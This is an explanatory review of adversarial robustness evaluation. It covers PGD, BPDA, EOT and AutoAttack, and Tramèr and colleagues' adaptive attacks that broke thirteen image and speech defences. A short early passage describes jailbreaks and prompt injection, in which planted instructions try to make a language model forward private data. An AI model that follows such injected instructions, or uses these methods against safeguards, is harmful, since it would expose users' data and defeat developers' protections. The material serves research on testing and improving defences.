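# Hand-tuned attacks in adversarial evaluation: their cost, their quality and their effect on robustness estimates

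## What an attack configuration is and why it limits what a test can show

Adversarial evaluation measures how well a machine-learning system withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. Typically, a research group proposes a defence, which is a change to a model or the system around it that should make attacks fail. The same group then attacks the defended system and publishes the share of attacks that succeeded. That share depends on the defence, but also on the attack configuration: the attack's algorithm, the quantity it raises or lowers, its settings, its starting points, and the computation or human time behind it. Since the late 2010s, outsiders have repeatedly used their own configurations to attack defences with good published scores, and found that far more attacks succeeded. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who attacked the system and how.

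An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard case, the attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on language models that differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the model's safeguards and obtain content the developer wanted withheld. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read for the user, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them and, for example, forward private data. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current language models enforce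 no security boundary between an application's instructions and the untrusted text beside them.

No system can withstand an attacker who may do anything, so a test needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients (how the output changes as each input value changes), to black-box access, where the attacker sees only outputs. For images, capabilities are usually defined by a cap on the size of the change. Under one common cap, no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attacker who exceeds the cap has not broken the defence, because its designers never claimed to stop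 such changes. The designers must assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and lacks only small, replaceable secrets such as freshly drawn random numbers.

An attacker's capabilities are much harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a cap on pixel changes makes sense because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, the right answer would change too, and the new output would not show a flaw in the classifier. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever the input, so there is no obvious limit to place on the attacker's text.

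### Why a measured score is only an upper bound

Let $D$ be a set of test images $x$ with correct labels $y$, let $f$ be the classifier, and let $a(x)$ be the altered image that configuration $a$ produces within the cap. Robust accuracy is the share of images the classifier still gets right under attack:

$$\mathrm{RA}_a=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}[f(a(x))=y]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Attack success rate is the share the classifier gets wrong:

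$$\mathrm{ASR}_a=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}[f(a(x))\neq y]=1-\mathrm{RA}_a$$

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts an image that the classifier mislabels even without an attack as a successful attack. Other papers leave such images out, so their attack success rate and robust accuracy don't add up to one. A language model's free text has no single correct label, so its attack success rate is the number of goals achieved divided by the number attempted, under stated rules for attempts and grading.

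What the designers of a defence would really like to know is how the classifier fares against the worst permitted change, whether or not anybody has found it. Write $S(x)$ for the set of all permitted versions of $x$. True robust accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{RA}^{*}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\min_{x'\in S(x)}\mathbb{1}[f(x')=y]$$

An actual attack searches part of $S(x)$ and returns one member of it. Its term for that image cannot be smaller than the minimum over the whole set, so $\mathrm{RA}_a\geq\mathrm{RA}^{*}$ for every attack $a$. A successful attack proves that an image can be broken, but a failed attack does not prove that the image is safe, because it may have searched the wrong part of $S(x)$. A weaker attack breaks fewer images and so makes the defence look more robust.

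Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the same argument in terms of expected loss and call the gap between the true and the measured figure "obscurity". Unlike the sampling error from a random test set, which can go in either direction and shrinks as the set grows, the gap left by a weak attack always makes the defence look more robust than it is, and testing on ten times as many images will not close it.

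The gap also differs between defences, which can reverse their ranking. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Uesato and colleagues list two defences under the same cap. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, had 75% robust accuracy against the kind of attack its designers used. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, had 47%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that, under stronger attacks, PixelDefend fell to 9% while adversarial training stayed at 47%.

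The difficulty remains. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue that a high score on the suite of attacks now standard for image classifiers may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the suite cannot show which. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness, but the proofs that Carlini and colleagues reviewed in 2019 covered only small changes to the particular images checked. The inequality also assumes that every recorded success is genuine. That assumption is safe for a mislabelled image but less safe for language models. Rando and colleagues warn that many automated graders of language models count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack.

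### Projected gradient descent and the choices it leaves open

The most popular test of an image classifier is the form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied in detail. PGD needs a loss function, which the attacker tries to increase as a proxy for causing a misclassification. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L=-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label.

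1. Start from a random point within the cap around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed further from the original than the cap allows. This is the projection.
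5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then check the label. If it is still correct, restart from another random point.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

where $\Pi_{S(x)}$ is the projection. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because raising a loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. This assumes that the gradient gives PGD a useful direction, but *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that this assumption easily fails. When a classifier is almost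 certain of the correct label, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, this happened for nearly every pixel value. Croce and Hein divided the classifier's raw class scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, and the same attack then gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

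So an evaluator has a good deal to settle before a run:

- The loss function. Averaged over 43 defended classifiers, the version of ordinary PGD that did best most often in Croce and Hein's comparison gave a robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy. With a loss that compares the correct label's raw score with its closest rival's, it gave 50.42%.
- The step size. The result depends heavily on it, and with a fixed step the loss tends to stop rising after a few iterations.
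- The number of steps. Under the cap of 8, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that took a million.
- The starting point. A random offset from the original image can cut the size of the change needed by 10%.
- The number of restarts. Earlier work had found at least ten random starting points effective.
- The target. Aiming at each wrong label in turn sometimes works where pushing away from the correct one does not.
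- The treatment of parts of the defence that are random or have no gradient.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner supplied the tools now usually used for the last item. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) handles a component without a usable gradient. The attacker runs the real component when computing the model's output but replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If the component is a filter that barely changes the image, the attacker can just leave it out when computing the gradient. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles a defence that randomises its input or its own workings, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker computes the gradient for several draws at each step and follows the average. Using these tools and one other technique, the three researchers completely broke six of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference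 and partly broke a seventh.

The choice of software library can also affect an attack's results. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, ran the same self-adjusting version of PGD from different public libraries and scored each by how closely it approached the best result of all the attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, one library's version scored 90.9% and another's 26%. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the loss function, which a user who calls the attack by name may never check.

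### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed before the defence exists or without regard to it, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the defence being tested. The same algorithm can be used either way. PGD is static at its default settings, but adaptive if the tester chooses a gradient substitute after reading the defence's code. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against static attacks of very limited use, because researchers developed the existing attacks and their default settings by working on earlier defences.

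Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that by 2020 nearly all new defences for image classifiers came with some adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017. They still got past all thirteen of the defences they attacked. Designers had commonly reused an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence without asking how it should change to suit their own, so the attack was not really adapted to the defence being tested.

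Later work on language models did not meet even this standard. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that designers were testing defences on fixed lists of old attack prompts, on generic automated searches with small compute budgets, or on both. Part of the reason is that attacks on text can take a lot of computation. Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, and one well-known gradient-guided search uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). Compute budgets are also hard to compare. The research toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025) records model calls, elapsed time and arithmetic operations. It counts the computation used to find a prompt separately from that used to sample answers to it, because some attacks use nearly all their computation on the first and others on the second.

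### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels all 100 test images correctly when they are not attacked. An evaluator runs PGD in two configurations, A with cross-entropy loss and B with a different loss and more restarts.

| Configuration | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70% |
| B | 25 | 75% |
| A and B as a suite | 45 | 55% |

Ten images fall to both configurations, so the pair breaks 30 + 25 − 10 = 45. An evaluator who had run only the better attack would have published 70%, and the classifier is the same one in every row. B is the weaker attack on average, and it still breaks 15 images that A missed. This is why Carlini and colleagues want results reported image by image, taking the attacker's best result on each image and averaging afterwards:

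$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\min_{a}\mathbb{1}[f(a(x))=y]\;\leq\;\min_{a}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}[f(a(x))=y]$$

Here the left side is 55% and the right side is 70%. They add that, in practice, the single best attack often comes very close to the image-by-image figure. A gap of 15 points would therefore be unusual and suggest that neither configuration suits the defence very well. The 55% is also only an upper bound, which a third configuration might lower.

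### Where the expert's time goes

Tramèr and colleagues first read the paper that proposes a defence, looking for reasons the defence might fail despite its tests. They then study the source code for more reasons.

Getting a defence to run can take longer than attacking it. Carlini and colleagues report that attackers spent five times as long re-implementing the 2018 conference defences as evaluating them. Published code often doesn't solve this problem. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) began with 211 papers that had code available and could reproduce the defences of only 46. Most of the 211 still failed after a few hours of manual effort, mainly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions.

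Once the code runs, the expert forms a hypothesis about what is stopping existing attacks and writes a loss function to get round it. Tramèr and colleagues ask that the loss be consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Many of the evaluations they examined used inconsistent losses, and even a perfect optimiser may maximise such a loss without finding an adversarial example. The expert then chooses an algorithm and tunes its settings, which can change success rates by an order of magnitude. Most first attempts have to be redone using what the expert learned from them. An attack that finds nothing looks much the same whether the defence is sound or the attack code contains a mistake, so Tramèr and colleagues keep their attacks as simple as they can and add complexity only when a simpler version has failed.

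Few researchers hand-tune attacks on other people's defences. In 2019, about one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that fell to adaptive attacks in earlier research. It predicts that this pattern will not recur with language models, because attacking them takes so much more time and computation that many researchers will lack the means or the incentive. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a re-evaluation of twelve language-model defences.

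## Thirteen defences attacked by hand in 2020

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) was one of two earlier papers that set the pattern for attacking other people's defences by hand. Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples. For each detector, they wrote a new loss function to find images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. They found that the most obvious loss often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

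One of the ten detectors runs the classifier many times with different neurons switched off at random, and rejects an image if the answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a loss modelled on one that had worked against other detectors, but it still caught 60% of their images. They traced the failure to the detector's measure of disagreement, which left their algorithm unable to balance the terms of its loss. They then averaged the ordinary loss over several copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off at random, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. This was the only detector they considered not completely broken, because on CIFAR-10 it forced them to make changes about five times as large, though still too small for a person to see.

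A year later, Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine conference defences they examined shared a weakness they called obfuscated gradients, in which the attacker gets a gradient that is missing, random, or too small or large to use. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's abrupt steps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves alone. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over those choices and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to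 zero.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, about a third of the defences in that 2018 study came with an adaptive test. By 2020 such tests were almost universal, and the team wanted to know whether better testing had produced better defences.

### Selection, routine and results

Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry chose thirteen defences from papers recently accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Twelve protect image classifiers and one protects a speech-recognition system. The researchers wanted each defence to illustrate a different idea, so they left out any that they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They reported on every defence they selected, whatever the outcome. Because they didn't choose the thirteen at random, the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for defences in general.

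Earlier papers of this kind had usually printed only the attack that worked. Tramèr and colleagues thought this partly explained why designers kept copying old attacks, so they wrote up each case in the order they had done the work, including failed attempts. They described the defence, listed the weaknesses they had suspected after reading the paper and code, reported their first experiments, gave the final attack and drew lessons from it. They also sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences. Twelve teams replied, and all twelve accepted that the attacks worked.

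At most nine of the thirteen defences had already faced adaptive attacks in their original papers, so the claim that almost all had needs qualifying. Tramèr and colleagues say in their own case descriptions that four of the papers contain no adaptive evaluation: those on the sparse Fourier transform, the Max-Mahalanobis loss, error-correcting codes and EMPIR.

All thirteen teams claimed white-box robustness. In the table, caps on pixel changes use a 0 to 255 scale, and percentages are robust accuracy unless marked otherwise. The attacker wants any wrong label, except in the speech case, where the goal is a particular transcription. For ME-Net and the Max-Mahalanobis loss, the "claimed" column gives what Tramèr and colleagues measured before improving the attack. They quote no claimed figure for the generative classifier, but *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*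 (2018), which introduced it, describes its detection methods as effective against many recent attacks.

| Defence | Idea | Data and cap | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Makes the network's output jump, so that gradients mislead | CIFAR-10, 8 | 13.1%; 50.7% with adversarial training | 0%; 0.16% |
| Odds detector | Rejects images whose class scores shift under noise | CIFAR-10, 8 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0%, no attacks detected |
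| Generative classifier | Models how each class gives rise to images | CIFAR-10, 8 | No figure | 1% or less |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image before classifying it | MNIST digits, 55 pixels changed by any amount | Over 75% | Attacks need a median of 14.8 pixels (15 with no defence) |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network with a different loss | CIFAR-10, 8 | 24% | Under 0.5% |
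| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each sort the classes into two groups | CIFAR-10, 8 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their predictions | CIFAR-10, 2.55 | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | Takes a majority vote of networks with different numerical precision | CIFAR-10, 25.5 (claimed) and 8 (re-measured) | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency | Compares the transcription of part of a recording with that of the whole | Speech, no cap | Attacks often fail | All attacks succeed; median change 46 (41 with no defence) on a scale of 65,536 |
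| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others and averages the answers | CIFAR-10, 8 | 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | CIFAR-10, 8 | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one detector per class | CIFAR-10, 8, with 5% false alarms | 30% and 55% (two versions) | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Tests how the image reacts to noise and to an attack | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 25.5 | 37.4% and 49% of attacks detected, with 20% false alarms | 0% and under 1%, no attacks detected |

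The attacks reduced eight of the defences to 5% accuracy or less. The Fourier defence didn't increase the size of the change an attacker needs, and the speech defence increased it only slightly. The other three kept some accuracy, but nearly all of mixup inference's accuracy came from the underlying network, which scored 42.5% without the defence. But Tramèr and colleagues couldn't get ME-Net's accuracy below 10% even when they attacked its network directly, without the step that drops and reconstructs pixels. They concluded that training on damaged images had made the network somewhat robust.

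Several designers had also claimed that their defence worked best in combination with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found instead that k-Winners-Take-All, ME-Net and one version of asymmetrical adversarial training all did worse than adversarial training alone. This is probably because adversarial training makes a network resist whichever attack is used to generate its training images. If that attack works badly against the defence, the network is never trained on the images that a better attack would find.

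### k-Winners-Take-All

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, with an activation function applied to the output of each. The usual function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced it with one that keeps the $k$ largest values in the layer and sets all the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

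Suppose a layer produces the four values (3.00, 2.01, 2.00, 0.50) and $k$ is 2. The function passes on (3.00, 2.01, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value by 0.02, the function passes on (3.00, 0, 2.02, 0). The next layer then applies different weights, so its output jumps. The gradient at the original image only describes changes that keep the same two values largest, so it doesn't capture the jump. In a deep network, one swap can cause many more in later layers. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a wide enough layer with random weights, even small changes to the input will almost certainly alter which values are kept. Training still works because such jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the image does.

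They knew about the 2018 attacks and argued that BPDA, the smooth-substitute technique, would fail here. They knew of no smooth substitute for their function, and expected the errors of any substitute to build up from layer to layer. They tested the defence with PGD, three other gradient-based attacks and a transfer attack, which creates adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. In the strongest version, $k$ was a tenth of each layer. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.7% with adversarial training, against 0% and 43.6% for the same network with ReLU. (Tramèr and colleagues quote the second figure as 50.0%.)

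On reading the paper, Tramèr and colleagues questioned its assumption that an attack using gradients must be stronger than one using only outputs. As a counterexample, they describe an undefended network whose final scores are rounded very finely. Its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, but an attacker can still make small changes to the image and see from the scores which changes help. They also thought the transfer attack was too weak to be conclusive, since even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The gradient-based attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts.

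They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down without steady progress, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the classifier's scores very close to an unaltered image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. PGD was following gradients that were valid only on its current flat stretch.

This suggested averaging over a larger neighbourhood. If $L$ is the loss, its average over random changes $\delta$, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, has no jumps. An attacker can estimate the gradient of this average from outputs alone by comparing the loss at pairs of opposite points:

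$$g(x)=\frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j$$

If the loss is higher at $x+\delta_j$ than at $x-\delta_j$, the pair pushes the estimate towards $\delta_j$. Tramèr and colleagues set $\sigma$ equal to the cap and used $M=20{,}000$ changed copies of the image at each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. Robust accuracy fell to 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training. The method avoids the difficulty Xiao and colleagues described because it smooths the output of the whole network and needs no substitute for each layer.

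It is unclear which calculation produced these figures. Tramèr and colleagues say in their conference paper that they estimated gradients by finite differences, as in the formula above. The formula in their longer version instead averages the network's own gradients at the changed copies, which would leave out the jumps between flat stretches. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later study of recent defences, describes the attack as a white-box one with a special averaging technique, and says that Tramèr and colleagues suggested a query-based attack but did not test it. Accuracy collapsed whichever calculation they used, but the case is weaker evidence for output-only attacks if the longer version's formula is the right one.

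### Turning a Weakness into a Strength

Classifiers usually keep the same label for a natural photograph when someone adds random noise to it, yet a gradient-guided attack can change that label in a few steps. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, proposed using this combination as a sign that nobody has tampered with an image. Their detector applies two kinds of test:

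- It adds random noise and rejects the image if the classifier's probabilities change too much.
- It attacks the image itself with PGD and rejects it if the label takes too many steps to change. One version of this test aims at a chosen label and another at any different label.

An adversarial image that only just crosses into the wrong class should fail the noise test. The attacker can push it further into that class so that it passes, but PGD should then need more steps to move it out again.

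Yu and colleagues built an adaptive attack with four terms in its loss, which the attacker tries to lower:

$$\mathcal{L}^{*}=\lambda\mathcal{L}_1+\mathcal{L}_2+\mathcal{L}_3+\mathcal{L}_4$$

Minimising $\mathcal{L}_1$ pushes an image towards the wrong label, and minimising $\mathcal{L}_2$ keeps its label stable under noise. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_3$ and $\mathcal{L}_4$ makes the label easy to change with a single gradient step, towards another class or away from the current one. At worst, the detector caught 49% of attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 37.4% on CIFAR-10. It also rejected 20% of natural images and took about five seconds to check each image. These figures are modest, but an earlier detector caught almost nothing under the same conditions. During the attack, $\mathcal{L}_2$ returned to its low starting value while $\mathcal{L}_3$ stayed high. Yu and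 colleagues concluded that an attacker could not pass both tests.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the conflict came from the loss instead. The loss had four terms, only the first of which had an adjustable weight, and even two terms are often hard to balance. They also noticed that in one setting the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on raw class scores. Success rates with these two losses normally differ by a few percentage points at most.

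Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reason in the code. Standard PGD under this kind of cap uses only the sign of the gradient, but this implementation also used its size. With cross-entropy, that size can be 0.00001 or less when the classifier is confident, so the attack hardly changes the image. The detector's own PGD test did the same, which made the number of steps a poor measure of how far an image was from another class. Yu and colleagues told them that they had intentionally not taken the sign. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defence would probably have worked better if they had.

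For their own attack they dropped the combined loss. They ran 100 steps of standard PGD to get an image $x'$ that the classifier confidently mislabels, and then looked for a suitable blend of $x'$ and the original $x$:

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x$$

At $\alpha=1$ the image is deep in the wrong class, and at $\alpha=0$ it is the original. An image somewhere between them might pass both kinds of test. They first tried 1,000 values of $\alpha$. This took several minutes per image because the detector runs PGD on every candidate, and it sometimes failed because the right value was below 0.0001 and fell between the points tried.

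They replaced the grid with a binary search:

1. Test the blend halfway along the current range.
2. If it withstands noise but lies too far from another class, move towards the original.
3. If it fails the noise test but passes the other, move towards $x'$.
4. If it passes both, stop. If it fails both, make a new $x'$ and start again.

Halving the range fourteen times narrows it to less than 0.0001, while an evenly spaced grid would need 10,000 tests for the same precision. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacked images. Images that pass both tests therefore exist and are easy to find, so the trade-off that Yu and colleagues had observed came from their attack.

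### Recurring faults in the original tests

ME-Net was one of the papers that reused an older attack. It used BPDA to get gradients through its reconstruction step, but didn't average over the random choice of dropped pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. Mixup Inference ran several attacks that each ignored the defence, then averaged the finished images. It should have averaged the gradients during a single attack, because combining failed attacks is unlikely to produce a good one.

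An attack that averages gradients can still fail if it pursues the wrong goal. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a detector that compares an image's class scores with and without added noise, and tested it against PGD with averaging over the noise. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this attack made the images stable under noise but also made the classifier unusually confident, which the detector picks up too. They instead chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until its raw scores matched those of the ordinary image. The simpler version of the detector caught only 17% of these images, and none once they added averaging over the noise. Another group had independently published a very similar attack in 2019.

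A subtler fault is an inconsistent loss, which can rise without the attack getting any stronger. Vanishing gradients are a different problem, because the loss may represent the right goal but its gradients are too small to guide the attack towards it.

The clearest example is asymmetrical adversarial training. In one version, each class $i$ has a detector that gives the image a score $h_i$. The highest score decides the label, and the system rejects the image if even that score is too low. For an image $x'$ with correct label $y$, the designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes:

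$$L(x',y)=\max_{i\neq y}h_i(x')$$

Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2. An attack that adds 4 to both raises this loss from 2 to 6, yet the label doesn't change, since 9 still beats 6. Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong class $t$ at a time and maximised its lead over all the others:

$$L_t(x')=h_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t}h_i(x')$$

In the same example this loss stays at −3, and it becomes positive only when the label changes to $t$. Once the loss was slightly above zero, they raised $h_t$ itself so that the system would accept the image. They did this for all nine wrong classes and kept the best result, which cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

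An attack can succeed without a consistent loss, however. EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of all three networks' probabilities, knowing that this loss was inconsistent, and still reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

Complicated attacks failed for reasons that were hard to see. The generative classifier combines three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector, and its designers had attacked all of it at once. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms varied much between classes, and PGD on that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%. They first tried to fool the detector by directly minimising the statistic it checks, which was slow and unsuccessful, then succeeded by imitating the internal features of an image from another class. They also found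 that the version for handwritten digits mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given try, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier mislabelled it.

With ensemble diversity, the designers had only to run their attack properly. They had used many attacks, but several were close relatives of PGD, and those ran for just 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues changed the settings one after another:

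| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The different attack repeated | 0% |

The last attack starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong and works back towards the original. It wasn't available when the designers published their defence, but they could have made all the earlier changes to the attack, which brought accuracy down to 7%.

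### The argument that adaptive attacks cannot be automated

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence, and that no automated tool will ever evaluate defences comprehensively. They point out that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. They also propose an informal version of a "no-free-lunch" theorem, in which somebody can build a defence that stops any given attack but is still not robust. k-Winners-Take-All is close to an example, since it stops ordinary PGD but not an attack that averages over a neighbourhood.

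Tramèr and colleagues also compare their results with those of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed suite of attacks. Croce and Hein had tested it on four of the same defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to many of the others, such as those that detect and reject adversarial images.

These arguments make a good case against relying on any fixed set of attacks, but they don't show that designing attacks can't be automated. The no-free-lunch principle applies to an attack chosen before the defence, whereas a program that examined the defence and then designed an attack would be doing what the four researchers did. They didn't test such a program. They also say that all the techniques they used were already well known and that the skill lay in choosing and combining them, which leaves open whether a program could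 learn to do the same.

The conference's reviewers raised similar doubts about the paper by Tramèr and colleagues. One agreed with the claim in general but noted that PGD with better settings had broken many of the defences, and asked how many of the thirteen needed a careful adaptive attack. Another asked whether the recurring faults could be turned into automated strategies. The authors' reply largely satisfied both, and the second welcomed the evidence that hand-designed attacks could outperform AutoAttack.

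The case descriptions suggest that the answer to the first reviewer's question is well below thirteen. Breaking ensemble diversity took better attack settings and a second existing attack. An existing attack broke the sparse Fourier transform defence once Tramèr and colleagues had made the whole defence differentiable, and PGD on an average of EMPIR's three networks broke EMPIR. Breaking the two noise-based detectors required much more insight into how they worked. Other researchers have since tried automated search on some of the same defences and, more recently, AI agents that design attacks themselves.

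### What the paper records about effort

Tramèr and colleagues give scattered figures for computation but don't say how many hours people spent on each defence, how many versions of an attack they tried, or how they divided the work. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper whether the original designers would have found the same attacks with the same effort, or whether they lacked the necessary experience. The attackers did have less rebuilding to do than in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of their ten detectors because the designers hadn't released code. Code for all thirteen of the 2020 defences was public or available on request.

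Tramèr and colleagues sometimes limited their testing because of the computation it required. One variant of ME-Net takes about a second to process each image, and adversarial training with it would have needed around ten years of processor time. They couldn't get a trained copy, so they left that combination untested. They stopped attacking mixup inference at 43.9% accuracy because each run took so much computation, though they thought more steps or restarts would probably lower the figure. For asymmetrical adversarial training, they doubled the number of steps to 200 and used 10 restarts, which lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

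## A fixed attack suite and an automated search compared on 24 defences

Two programs automate part of the work of attacking a defence. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every classifier. Adaptive AutoAttack, or A3, tries many attack configurations on each defence and keeps those that fool it on the most images. In 2021, A3's developers ran both on the same 24 defences. The results show how much an evaluator gains by fitting the attack to the defence, and for which kinds of defence this matters.

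### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss, and replaced both. Their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step size as it runs, so the user chooses only the number of steps. With the 100 steps that AutoAttack uses, it works like this:

1. Begin with a step of twice the cap, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range.
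2. Pause at fixed checkpoints, after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and look back at the steps since the previous checkpoint.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of those steps raised the loss. Halve it too if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size stayed the same there.
4. After halving, return to the best point so far and continue from it.

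APGD starts with large steps to search widely, then takes smaller ones to refine the best point it has found. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The exceptions were mainly defences with obfuscated gradients, for which one extreme step size happened to work best.

The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), doesn't depend on the scale of the classifier's raw scores. Let $z_y$ be the correct class's score, and let $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ be the highest and third-highest scores of all the classes:

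$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

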